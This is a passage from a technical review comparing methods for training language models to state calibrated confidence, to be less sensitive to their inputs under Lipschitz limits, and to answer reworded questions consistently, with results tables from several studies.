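RLCR makes the second response more probable, including its wrong reasoning, because its low confidence was appropriate. If confidence is unrelated to the reasoning, these errors tend to cancel out over many samples, but they make learning noisier. The problem should be worst on hard questions, because RLCR's extra reward for a right response shrinks as confidence falls, and differences in confidence can then easily outweigh differences in correctness.

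### How DCPO separates the rewards

Ma and colleagues' own method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), removes this problem by giving the answer and the confidence separate credit. For each question, training goes as follows:

1. The model writes eight responses, each with its reasoning and answer, then a marker and a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO's formula turns these rewards into advantages, which apply only to the tokens of the reasoning and answer.
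3. Each confidence has a target halfway between the response's own result and the share of the eight that were right. Its reward is minus the absolute distance from the target, with an extra penalty for a malformed response.
4. The same formula turns the confidence rewards into a second set of advantages, which apply only to the confidence tokens.

If two of the eight answers are right, the share is 0.25, so the target is 0.625 for a right answer and 0.125 for a wrong one. The share is a steadier signal than a single result, but it is the same for every response to the question. Including the individual result trains the model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

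On the five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO averaged 60.8 per cent with an ECE of 0.128. Plain GRPO reached 60.4 per cent, and RLCR 56.5 with an ECE of 0.139. On three programming benchmarks DCPO averaged 51.5 per cent, GRPO 51.4 and RLCR 48.2. Ma and colleagues then removed parts of the method:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Group share only as target | 60.5% | 0.209 |
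| Individual result only as target | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| Without separate credit | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| Calibration trained off-policy | 56.3% | 0.223 |

In both DCPO and RLCR, the model writes a confidence number during training, so DCPO's result shows that writing the number need not reduce accuracy. The version without separate credit was worse at both accuracy and calibration. This looks more like poor learning than a trade-off, because in a trade-off calibration would have improved as accuracy fell. Ma and colleagues also found that the size of the gradient fluctuated sharply under RLCR and much less under DCPO.

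DCPO's calibration has weaker theoretical support than its results suggest. Its theorem requires a strictly proper scoring rule, and absolute error isn't one. In the example above, a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones should state a confidence of 0.25. But it earns more reward by stating 0.125, which matches the target exactly for six of the eight responses. The average penalty is then 0.125, compared with 0.188 for stating 0.25. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the mixed target causes a bias even with squared error, because it pulls the best confidence for each answer towards the average for the question.

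### Results from other groups

In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with the same model, training data and benchmarks, and found larger losses. RLCR's accuracy was 9.9 points below that of a model trained with plain GRPO. DCPO's was 5.0 points below, although it had matched GRPO in the original study. RLCR was also better calibrated than DCPO, with an ECE of 0.105 compared with 0.139, which reversed the original order. Asking the GRPO model for its confidence lowered its accuracy by 0.8 points on MATH-500, 4.3 on AIME 2024 and 1.7 on AIME 2025, so the prompt probably explains only a small part of RLCR's 9.9-point loss.

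Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, got almost the opposite result with the same model. Qwen3-8B trained on Big-Math averaged 66.6 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks with ordinary RLVR and 66.0 with RLCR. On AIME 2024 the difference was one problem out of 30. In other domains RLCR was 3.8 points ahead, mostly because RLVR had made the model less accurate on one set of factual questions. The two groups clearly measured accuracy differently, since Qwen3-8B, before either group trained it, scored 64 per cent on MATH-500 for Lee and Lee and 85 for Ma and colleagues.

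RLCR reduced accuracy much more for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Its average accuracy fell from 59.5 per cent with RLVR to 52.1 per cent with RLCR, but 5 of those 7.4 points come from AMC 2023, where it solved ten fewer of the 40 problems with RLCR.

In RL-ARC, the method that Lee and Lee propose, the model also reports its confidence in its reasoning. With c for confidence in the answer and r for confidence in the reasoning, RL-ARC subtracts 0.4(c − r)² from RLCR's reward when the answer is right and 0.15r² when it is wrong. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on two of the three models. Qwen2.5-7B reached 56.5 per cent, compared with 56.9 under RLVR and 54.8 under RLCR, and the Llama model reached 56.7. The extra terms slightly reward understating confidence, so for an answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right,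 the confidence that earns the highest expected reward is about 0.47.

The gain on Qwen2.5-7B may also be partly due to chance. When Lee and Lee raised both weights together in small steps, accuracy on mathematics was 55.9, 54.1, 56.5 and then 57.6 per cent. If similar settings can differ by 2 points, a 2-point difference between single runs of RLVR and RLCR is weak evidence about the reward's effect on accuracy.

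Calibration looks easier to add when the answer is a single choice. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on 500 everyday reasoning questions or 500 content-moderation decisions. They measured confidence as the probability of the token that states the final choice. Averaged over the three models and four test sets, supervised fine-tuning reached 83.2 per cent accuracy with an ECE of 0.063, and GRPO reached 86.0 per cent with an ECE of 0.133. The supervised models answered without reasoning, which probably explains much of their lower accuracy.

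The researchers also tested why GRPO leaves this kind of confidence uncalibrated. In 95 to almost 100 per cent of responses sampled from the untrained models, the decision token had a probability above 0.99, so reinforcement learning had hardly any uncertain responses to reinforce. When they replaced the reasoning in a response with reasoning that supported another choice, the decision flipped in 92 to 100 per cent of cases, again with near-certainty. The decision token merely copies the reasoning's conclusion, so its probability contains little information about whether that conclusion is right.

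Their remedy keeps GRPO for all other tokens and trains the decision token with cross-entropy, the loss used in supervised fine-tuning. After a right answer, the target gives the chosen option a probability of 1. After a wrong one, it spreads the probability evenly over all the options. Average accuracy was 86.3 per cent, with individual changes from −2.7 to +2.5 points, and ECE fell to 0.085. They chose the checkpoint that did best on the test set for both GRPO and the new method, which biases the accuracy figures upward.

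The even spread leaves some overconfidence. For a yes-or-no decision with a 70 per cent chance of being right, the average target is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Correcting plain GRPO after training often worked better. Yaldiz and colleagues applied isotonic regression, which maps each confidence to the accuracy observed on held-out questions. The corrected GRPO had a lower ECE than the uncorrected new method in five of six comparisons on content moderation.

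The table brings the comparisons together. Each pair shows the result without calibration training, then with it, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Method and study | Model | Test | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR (Damani and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 72.9%, 72.7% | 0.26, 0.10 |
| RLCR (Ma and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | Five mathematics benchmarks, same prompt | 57.4%, 56.5% | 0.37, 0.14 |
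| RLCR (Ma and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | Three programming benchmarks | 51.4%, 48.2% | 0.29, 0.19 |
| RLCR (Ma and colleagues) | Qwen3-14B | Five mathematics benchmarks | 64.3%, 59.8% | 0.22, 0.14 |
| RLCR (Ma and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | Five mathematics benchmarks | 14.1%, 10.6% | 0.55, 0.33 |
| RLCR (Ni and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | Five mathematics benchmarks | 9.9 points lower | 0.105 with RLCR |
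| DCPO (Ma and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | Five mathematics benchmarks | 60.4%, 60.8% | 0.25, 0.13 |
| DCPO (Ni and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | Five mathematics benchmarks | 5.0 points lower | 0.139 with DCPO |
| RLCR (Lee and Lee) | Qwen3-8B | Six mathematics benchmarks | 66.6%, 66.0% | 0.32, 0.16 |
| RLCR (Lee and Lee) | Qwen2.5-7B | Five mathematics benchmarks | 56.9%, 54.8% | 0.40, 0.22 |
| RLCR (Lee and Lee) | Llama-8B, distilled | Five mathematics benchmarks | 59.5%, 52.1% | 0.35, 0.29 |
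| Decision-token loss (Yaldiz and colleagues) | Qwen3, 1.7 to 8 billion | Four decision benchmarks | 86.0%, 86.3% | 0.13, 0.09 |

### Which explanation fits the results?

In Ma and colleagues' main experiment, prompt format accounts for up to 3 points of the 3.9-point accuracy gap between GRPO and RLCR. It can't explain the 4.3-point gap between RLCR and DCPO, because both methods train the model to state a confidence.

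Differences in task difficulty could explain much of the evidence. Damani and colleagues saw almost no loss of accuracy on questions that the model got right 60 to 70 per cent of the time. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B lost the most accuracy on AIME and LiveCodeBench and little on MATH-500 and an easier programming test. With Tan and colleagues' safe rewards, accuracy also fell most on DeepMath's difficult problems. Noisy credit should also do the most harm on difficult problems. But Lee and Lee found exceptions to this pattern. Their Qwen3-8B lost almost no accuracy on AIME, while their Qwen2.5-7B lost 7 points on MATH-500.

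Too little training seems a weaker explanation. If RLCR only learned more slowly, its accuracy should catch up with more steps, but Ni and colleagues saw accuracy decline under both RLCR and DCPO as calibration improved. Training can also fail to improve calibration. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B for 437 steps with an RLCR-style reward, and average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69 and 81 per cent. The runs were only lightly tuned. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests a possible cause: in this kind of training, the model learns only from confidence values it already produces. If it almost never writes "40 per cent", the reward has little chance to favour that number.

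Ni and colleagues attribute the loss to shared weights. DCPO gives the answer and the confidence separate credit, but both signals still update the same network, so learning one can disturb the other. That would explain why DCPO lost accuracy in their experiment, but not why it lost none in the original experiment. Sharing weights doesn't always reduce accuracy. Yaldiz and colleagues' method also updates a single model, and *SAVOR* (2026), which trains a model on images and text with a Brier penalty, reports that removing the calibration terms worsened calibration and changed accuracy little.

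Fan and colleagues attribute the problem to having the model write its confidence as a number. Sampling that number as text adds random variation to the reward, and in their tests, models trained with RLCR and DCPO came to state the equivalent of fewer than ten distinct confidence values. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens and reads confidence from their relative probability, so the calibration loss can adjust that probability directly instead of through a reward. They report that CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods they compared on mathematics and code.

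Noisy credit on hard problems best explains both the losses and DCPO's ablations, but the size of the effect is uncertain because most comparisons use single training runs and tests of 30 problems. A developer who can't risk any loss of accuracy can leave the model's training unchanged and use a separate network to estimate its confidence. Ni and colleagues trained a small network to do this from the model's internal states as it answers, using the same responses and results as GRPO. It reached an ECE of 0.096 and adds about 0.2 milliseconds to a response that takes 0.37 seconds. However, it needs access to the model's internal states, and it doesn't make the confidence that the model itself writes any more reliable.

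## Can a model's output be made to change smoothly with its input?

A developer can limit how much a network's output changes with its input, either by constraining the weights or by adding a penalty to the loss. Both methods require a way to measure the distance between inputs. For text, whether a small change in output is desirable depends on how that distance is measured.

### Distances between texts

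Text is discrete, so it can't change smoothly from "safe" to "unsafe". Inside a network, tokens are represented by vectors called embeddings, which can change by arbitrarily small amounts, but most points between two embeddings don't correspond to any text.

Suppose a network represents "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" as two vectors that lie 0.1 apart. A good model should think the drug is probably safe after reading the first sentence and probably unsafe after reading the second. If the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are +2 and −2. The Lipschitz constant must then be at least

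L ≥ |2 − (−2)| / 0.1 = 40

With L = 10, the log-odds could differ by at most 1, as with probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) states more generally that if two training points of different classes lie very close together, any classifier that gets both right has a large Lipschitz constant near them.

L has to be 40 only because this representation puts the sentences 0.1 apart. If another representation put them 2 apart, L = 2 would be enough. A good representation would place a sentence far from its negation and close to its rewordings, but building one is a large part of understanding the text.

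### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Distances are less of a problem for images, because a change in pixel values too small to see should never change the label. Yet an attacker can usually find an invisible change that makes an ordinary image classifier switch labels. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier gets right even after the worst change of size up to ε. Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on the worst changes that a search can find, raises robust accuracy but often lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

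*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argues that this loss can be unavoidable. In the paper's artificial task, each example has a label of +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the label 95 per cent of the time. Suppose there are also 10,000 weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the label. A single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance, but the average of all of them has the right sign 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can reverse the sign of the average while barely changing the strong feature.

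They prove that a classifier with accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ on this task, so 99 per cent accuracy allows at most 19 per cent robust accuracy. The strong feature is misleading in 5 cases out of 100, and a classifier with 99 per cent accuracy can make only one error. It must therefore follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of the misleading cases. When the attacker reverses the weak features in the other 95 cases, these look just like the misleading ones, and the classifier gets at least four-fifths of them wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95 per cent with or without an attack, but this is 4 points below the first classifier's accuracy without an attack, and more data can't close that gap.

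Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the classes in real image datasets don't overlap in this way. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the closest training images with different labels differ by 0.21 in at least one pixel value, about seven times the usual attack size of 0.031. A classifier can measure the distance from an image to each class and choose the nearest. If all classes are at least 2r apart, an image changed by less than r stays closer to its own class than to any other, so this classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to such changes. Its underlying scores also change smoothly with the image.

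This proves that such a classifier exists, but building it would require knowing every possible member of each class. The networks that Yang and colleagues trained fell well short. One of their methods, TRADES, adds a penalty for sensitivity:

loss = task loss + β · max over x′ within ε of x of d(f(x), f(x′))

The results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Measured sensitivity |
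|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 426 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 28 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13 |
| TRADES, β = 6, with dropout | 84.7% | 52.3% | 8 |

The last column shows the largest ratio of output change to input change that a search found near each test image, averaged over images. The penalty lowered accuracy by about 9 points, with almost all of the drop occurring at the lowest β. With β = 6 the network classified 98.9 per cent of its training images correctly, so it could fit smooth outputs to the data but generalized poorly. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy only slightly here. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, the larger of two networks lost no accuracy, scoring 99.6 per cent with TRADES and 99.5 per cent without it. *Intriguing Properties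 of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise attributes the problem to the difficulty of learning robust classifiers from limited data.

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, add that a Lipschitz limit alone doesn't restrict which labels a classifier can choose. If a network has Lipschitz constant L, dividing all its logits by L brings the constant down to 1 and, as with temperature scaling, leaves its choices unchanged. In the two-class case, they train 1-Lipschitz networks with the loss

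−log σ(τ · y · f(x))

where y is the label (+1 or −1), σ is the S-shaped logistic function and τ is a temperature. A large τ favours accuracy. A very small τ favours a large average margin, and they prove that the resulting classifier can be little better than a coin toss even when the classes don't overlap. They blame the default τ = 1 for part of the poor reputation of Lipschitz networks. With a well-chosen loss setting, a small one reached 88.2 per cent on CIFAR-10.

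### What carries over to language

A vocabulary is finite, so different texts of the same length are always some minimum distance apart, unless two tokens share an embedding. Yang and colleagues' theorem therefore applies to questions with one right answer, if r is small enough. But an r large enough to cover a change to a synonym may also cover a negation, whereas for images r can cover every invisible change without reaching another class. The theorem holds for any distance, so a distance that tracked meaning would help.

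The theorem doesn't apply to next-token prediction, because the same context can have many reasonable continuations. The rescaling argument also fails, because the model needs good probabilities as well as a good first choice. Dividing the log-odds in the drug example by 40 keeps both answers but lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.51. Béthune and colleagues claim that Lipschitz limits are harmless, but they exempt regression, where the size of the output matters.

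Tsipras and colleagues' argument probably carries over best to language models. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) restates it in general terms, arguing that a model can improve its accuracy on a fixed distribution by using every correlation, including those that break when conditions change. Text is full of such weak cues, such as a writer's style or a question's usual phrasing. A model that ignored them might score lower on a benchmark that contains them, even if it were more reliable elsewhere.

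### Why standard attention has no global bound

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks in which attention blocks alternate with feed-forward blocks. A feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately, while attention mixes information between tokens. For token i, attention computes a score for every token j, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and takes a weighted average:

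scoreᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼ / √d
outputᵢ = Σⱼ softmax(scoreᵢ)ⱼ · W_Vᵀ xⱼ

Here x is a token's vector, d its dimension, and the W's are learned matrices. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that the softmax's output changes by at most half as much as its input. But the score multiplies one input by another, so its sensitivity to one token grows with the size of the others. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) uses this to prove that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

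For example, let the tokens be single numbers t, M and −M, and set every matrix and √d to 1. At t = 0, the first token's scores are all zero, so the three tokens get equal weight and its output is 0. Increasing t slightly shifts weight from −M to M, and the output changes at a rate of (2M² + 1)/3, which is 67 for M = 10 and 6,667 for M = 100.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that a real model's inputs are bounded, because its vocabulary is finite and its input length is limited. The model therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the known bounds on that constant are large. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), they grow with both the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence.

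Researchers have tried several replacements for the attention score. One is the negative squared distance between tokens, but Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, note that this requires W_Q and W_K to be equal, which lowers performance. They instead use cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between vectors. For other variants, *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) derives bounds that don't depend on sequence length. According to the survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), whether a Lipschitz limit helps or hinders training is still an open question.

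### Training a transformer under a Lipschitz limit

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, enforced a limit throughout training. They changed the architecture first, then held down the weights:

1. Divide the attention scores by d instead of √d. If all the vectors going in have size 1, this makes attention 1-Lipschitz, up to a constant factor that they also correct for.
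2. Replace the usual x + block(x), which can double the Lipschitz constant at every block, with a weighted average, (1 − α)x + α · block(x), where α is 1 divided by the number of layers.
3. Remove layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector and can magnify tiny differences.
4. After every training step, limit each weight matrix's spectral norm, the most it can stretch any vector, to a chosen maximum σ_max.

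They tested several ways to carry out the last step. Suppose a matrix stretches three independent directions by 3, 1 and 0.5, and the limit σ_max is 1. Spectral normalization divides the whole matrix by 3, leaving stretches of 1, 0.33 and 0.17. Spectral capping reduces only the stretches above the limit, leaving 1, 1 and 0.5. Capping works well with Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a small, known spectral norm, because the cap can exactly offset the growth that each update may cause.

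In small experiments, the limit barely reduced performance. An image classifier with a bound of 15 matched the 45 per cent accuracy of one with a bound of 7,619, and it stayed more accurate under adversarial attack. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 predicted Shakespeare's text with a loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline, but that baseline used a different optimiser and may not have been well tuned.

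For their main test, which was harder, Newhouse and colleagues trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text, starting from a public benchmark in which people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. They measured accuracy as the share of next tokens predicted correctly.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
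| Benchmark baseline | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.28 | 148,480 |
| σ_max = 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.05 | 14 |
| σ_max = 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.57 | 292 |
| σ_max = 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.28 | 160 |

A loss of 5.05 corresponds to a perplexity of about 156, meaning the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 156 equally likely tokens. The baseline's perplexity is 27. The last model matched the baseline only after training on four times as much text. With equal training, even a bound of 10¹¹⁰ came with a drop of 2.9 points, though the changes to the architecture may account for part of that. A second unconstrained baseline scored only 37.4 per cent.

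### How much does a bound of 10²⁶⁴ guarantee?

A Lipschitz bound is an upper limit on the true Lipschitz constant, which may be far smaller. If two inputs lie a thousandth apart, a bound of 10²⁶⁴ guarantees only that the outputs differ by at most 10²⁶¹, a limit too large to be useful.

The bound is so large because the calculation multiplies the worst cases of all the blocks. With σ_max = 16, a feed-forward block with two matrices can stretch a difference by up to 16 × 16 = 256, or 227 after correcting for the function between them. If α is 1/12, each block multiplies the bound by about 20, and twelve blocks multiply it by more than 10¹⁵. Attention raises the bound much further, because its own bound depends on how large the activations (the numbers inside the network) could become. A real pair of inputs could reach the limit only if the direction each block stretches most lined up with the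 direction the next block stretches most.

The measured activations suggest that the network operates far from this worst case. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation was 160, roughly a thousandth of the baseline's. The constrained model also trained stably without layer normalization, whereas the same architecture without weight limits diverged. These results are useful for training, but small activations don't prove that small input changes have small effects on the output. Testing that would require perturbing the large models' inputs and measuring their outputs, as Newhouse and colleagues did for the image classifier.

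Even the bound of 10 protects only against small noise in the embeddings, not against a changed word. Distance here is the root mean square of the change in a vector, taking the largest value over all token positions. Embeddings have a size of at most 1 on this scale, so two unrelated tokens can be about 1.4 apart. Replacing one word with another could then change the logits by about 14 on average, enough to reverse an answer. Since the bound still lets the model react sharply to single words, the model's low accuracy probably comes from limiting every layer so tightly.

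### What a Lipschitz transformer can represent

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, show that the limit itself need not make a transformer less capable. They build each layer as a step of gradient descent on a convex (bowl-shaped) function. If the function's curvature is at most c, a step of size η multiplies the difference between two points by something between 1 − ηc and 1. If η is at most 2/c, the distance between the points can't grow, so a stack of these layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

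Furuya and colleagues study a transformer that takes a query token and a context and outputs a single number. They prove that for any target function that is 1-Lipschitz in the query and C-Lipschitz in the context, some transformer of this kind obeys the same limits and comes as close to the target as desired for every input in a bounded region. The theorem doesn't establish how large that transformer must be or whether training would find it. They add that safe step sizes are hard to certify in practice, and that the proof doesn't extend straightforwardly to outputs with many components, such as a language model's.

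The guarantee doesn't depend on the length of the context, but under the distance it uses, adding one word to a long text barely changes the context. The distance treats a context as a distribution over its tokens and measures how much of the distribution must move, and how far, to turn one context into another. Adding a word to a text of n words moves only 1/(n + 1) of the total. If no two tokens lie more than 2 apart, and word positions are ignored, inserting "not" into a 1,000-word leaflet changes the context by at most 0.002. For that insertion to change the log-odds by 4, C must be at least about 2,000. A theorem about all C-Lipschitz functions still covers a model with a C this large, but a model with a small C couldn't give the right answer.

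### Limiting weights without bounding the whole network

Several optimisers from 2026 control the size of weight matrices simply to train better. Lion, Hübler and colleagues (2026), in *Muown*, trace the growth of spectral norms under Muon to growth in the rows of the matrices. Controlling the rows lowered perplexity compared with Muon, AdamW and two other optimisers, in models with 124 million to 2.7 billion parameters. But a tighter limit isn't always better. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) describes optimisers, including MuonH, that return every matrix to a fixed size after each update. In *MuonGS* (2026), a method that lets the weights grow slowly reached lower perplexity than MuonH in long training runs.

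These results show that the weights can be controlled to some extent without losing accuracy, and that doing so can improve it. They don't give a useful bound on how much the whole network's output can change with its input, because the limits on each matrix multiply together, and even moderate limits have an extremely large product.

In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explicitly aim for continuity with their Lipschitz-Optimizer, which clips spectral norms, penalizes large weights and pulls the weights back towards their starting values. They tested it by fine-tuning on English text scrambled by rules such as reversing the word order. Perplexity fell by 4 to 7 per cent on all six scrambled versions, for example from 5.07 to 4.81 on fully reversed text.

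Jia and colleagues did not report the optimiser's results on the unscrambled text, so the gain may be unrelated to scrambling. The baseline also looks weak, because in their main experiment ordinary training brought the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to a perplexity of 4.18 on reversed text and the 1-billion-parameter version to 4.34. The constrained runs may therefore have learned faster without ending up better. They do report that the optimiser needed 200 steps to get as far as the original did in 500.

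### Penalties on sensitivity

SMART, a method from 2020, brought a penalty like that of TRADES to language models. It perturbs the token embeddings e instead of pixels:

loss = task loss + λ · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of d(f(e), f(e + δ))

FreeLB, from the same period, trains the model to give the right answer at the perturbed embeddings, without a separate penalty. R-Drop (2021) runs the same input through the network twice instead of searching for a bad perturbation. Dropout switches off different units each time, and training penalizes the KL divergence between the two outputs, averaged over both directions. If there are two options and the passes give the right one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the penalty is about 0.13. R-Drop therefore encourages stability under changes inside the network, which doesn't necessarily make the model stable under changes to its input.

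All three modestly raised accuracy when researchers fine-tuned models of that period, such as BERT and RoBERTa, which have a few hundred million parameters. This fits Tsipras and colleagues' finding that adversarial training can improve ordinary accuracy when training data are scarce, most clearly on MNIST, and reduces it when data are plentiful. Fine-tuning sets are often small, so a smoothness penalty can help by reducing overfitting. Current models, with billions of parameters and far more training, need that help less, so the earlier gains are weak evidence of how a penalty would affect their accuracy. CalMO's accuracy gains, which came with a similar penalty, are no stronger evidence, because they come from a small image classifier.

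The size of the perturbation, ε, matters more for text than for images. If "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" are 0.1 apart and ε is at least 0.1, the perturbations of the first sentence include the second, and SMART's penalty pushes the model to give both the same answer. If ε is below 0.05, the two sentences' neighbourhoods don't overlap, but they may be too small to include ordinary rewordings.

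## Does training for the same answer to reworded questions cost accuracy?

A penalty on embedding distances can't reliably distinguish a rewording from a negation. Developers can avoid this problem by collecting questions that mean the same thing and training the model to answer them alike. But training for agreement alone risks lowering accuracy, because a model that gives every question the same answer is perfectly consistent. Methods that also train the model toward correct answers, or keep it close to its own earlier answers, have mostly raised accuracy or changed it by only a few points.

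### Consistency and accuracy before any such training

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on the mathematics problems in GSM8K. All 13 were less accurate on average across wordings than on the original wording, by 3.3 to 6.4 percentage points. GPT-4.1's accuracy, for example, fell from 94.0 to 89.7 per cent.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models, mostly open ones from 2024 or earlier, on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions and five rewordings of each, written by GPT-4o mini. On average, a model's answer changed with the wording on 15 to 30 per cent of the questions, depending on the benchmark. More accurate models tended to be less consistent among those with up to 15 billion parameters (a correlation of −0.51), but more consistent among larger ones (0.79).

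The negative correlation probably comes largely from models that weren't really answering the questions. Six of the smaller models had almost identical scores on the six benchmarks, at about 22, 25, 23, 27, 22 and 25 per cent. Every question had four options, so we would expect this pattern if all six models chose the same option number every time. The positive correlation is also hard to interpret, because each data point is one model on one benchmark, and large models are both more accurate and more consistent on easy benchmarks. Neither correlation measures how accuracy changes when training raises consistency.

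Most of the models lost accuracy when the questions were reworded, including 28 of the 34 on MMLU. Lunardi and colleagues suspect the models had seen the older benchmarks during training. The evidence for this is thin, because the link between a benchmark's age and the loss of accuracy was not statistically significant. If they are right, the original wording is a weak cue of the kind Tsipras and colleagues describe.

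### A loss that a constant answer minimizes

Let p and p′ be a model's output distributions for two wordings of a question. A common consistency loss is the symmetric KL divergence:

consistency loss = ½ KL(p ‖ p′) + ½ KL(p′ ‖ p)

For a yes-or-no question, the loss simplifies to ½ (p − p′)(m − m′), where p and p′ are now the probabilities of "yes", and m and m′ are the log-odds. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) gives an example from MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images. For one chest X-ray, its log-odds were 8.75 for "Is there pleural effusion?" and −0.625 for "Is pleural fluid present?", which means the same thing. The probabilities of "yes" were therefore 0.9998 and 0.35, so the loss is about 3.05.

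The loss doesn't depend on the right answer and is zero whenever the two distributions are equal. So a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 for every image and question has a loss of zero.

Sadanandan and Behzadan ran into this solution when they trained MedGemma with the consistency loss alone. Before the end of the first pass through the training data, the model was answering "Yes" to everything, and its accuracy had dropped to chance. They then added the usual loss for the right answer y on both wordings:

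loss = consistency loss − λ · [log p(y) + log p′(y)]

With λ = 1, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 on a pair whose right answer is "no" has a loss of 9.2, so it can no longer get a low loss by always giving the same answer. This loss was used to train a small set of added weights, about 0.1 per cent of the model's size, on 500 pairs of questions from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays. Each cell shows the result before training, then after.

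| Test set | Accuracy | Flip rate | Average difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, 158 questions | 84.2%, 82.3% | 14.6%, 4.4% | 1.63, 0.33 |
| PadChest, 250 questions | 66.4%, 69.4% | 13.6%, 7.8% | 1.08, 0.35 |

Some of the consistency carried over to new data, since PadChest is a Spanish collection that played no part in training. The loss of accuracy on MIMIC-CXR amounts to three questions, but a test of 158 questions is too small to rule out a true loss of several points. Sadanandan and Behzadan compare the trained model only with the untrained one. Training on the right answers to both wordings would make the model more consistent even without the KL term, so it is unclear how much that term added.

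They placed the added weights in layers 15 to 19 because they found a feature in layer 17 that responded to the phrasing of a question. However, weights in the first 11 layers worked better, reducing the difference in log-odds by 86 per cent on validation questions, compared with 80 per cent for the middle layers and 63 per cent for late ones. Differences caused by wording may be easier to remove before later layers build on them.

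*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) applied a similar penalty to models that score how well a robot has carried out an instruction. Penalizing variation in the scores across rewordings made the scores more consistent and more accurate.

### Rewarding answers that agree

When answers are free text, training can reward a model for agreement between its answers to different wordings of a question. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) does this for systems that search a collection of documents and add the results to the model's prompt. Rewording a question can change both the search results and the model's response to them. With Llama-3.1-8B on the factual questions in TriviaQA, answers to different wordings agreed 77.8 per cent of the time, or 88.5 per cent when every wording came with the same documents.

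The method, called Con-RAG, trains the model and leaves the search unchanged:

1. A larger model writes six rewordings of each question.
2. The system searches separately for each rewording, and the model writes four answers to each.
3. Each answer earns a reward equal to its average similarity to the answers for the other rewordings.
4. GRPO compares the four answers to the same rewording and makes those with higher rewards more probable.

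With n rewordings and g answers to each, the reward for answer j to rewording i is

rᵢⱼ = 1/((n − 1)g) · Σ_{u ≠ i} Σₘ similarity(oᵢⱼ, oᵤₘ)

where o is the text of an answer. The similarity measure is BLEU, which counts shared words and short phrases. To save computation, the experiments compared each answer with only three others instead of all 20.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. If 12 of the 20 other answers are "Canberra", four are "Sydney" and four are "Melbourne", then "Canberra" earns 0.6, while "Sydney" and "Melbourne" each earn 0.2. Training therefore makes the most common answer more common, whether or not it is right.

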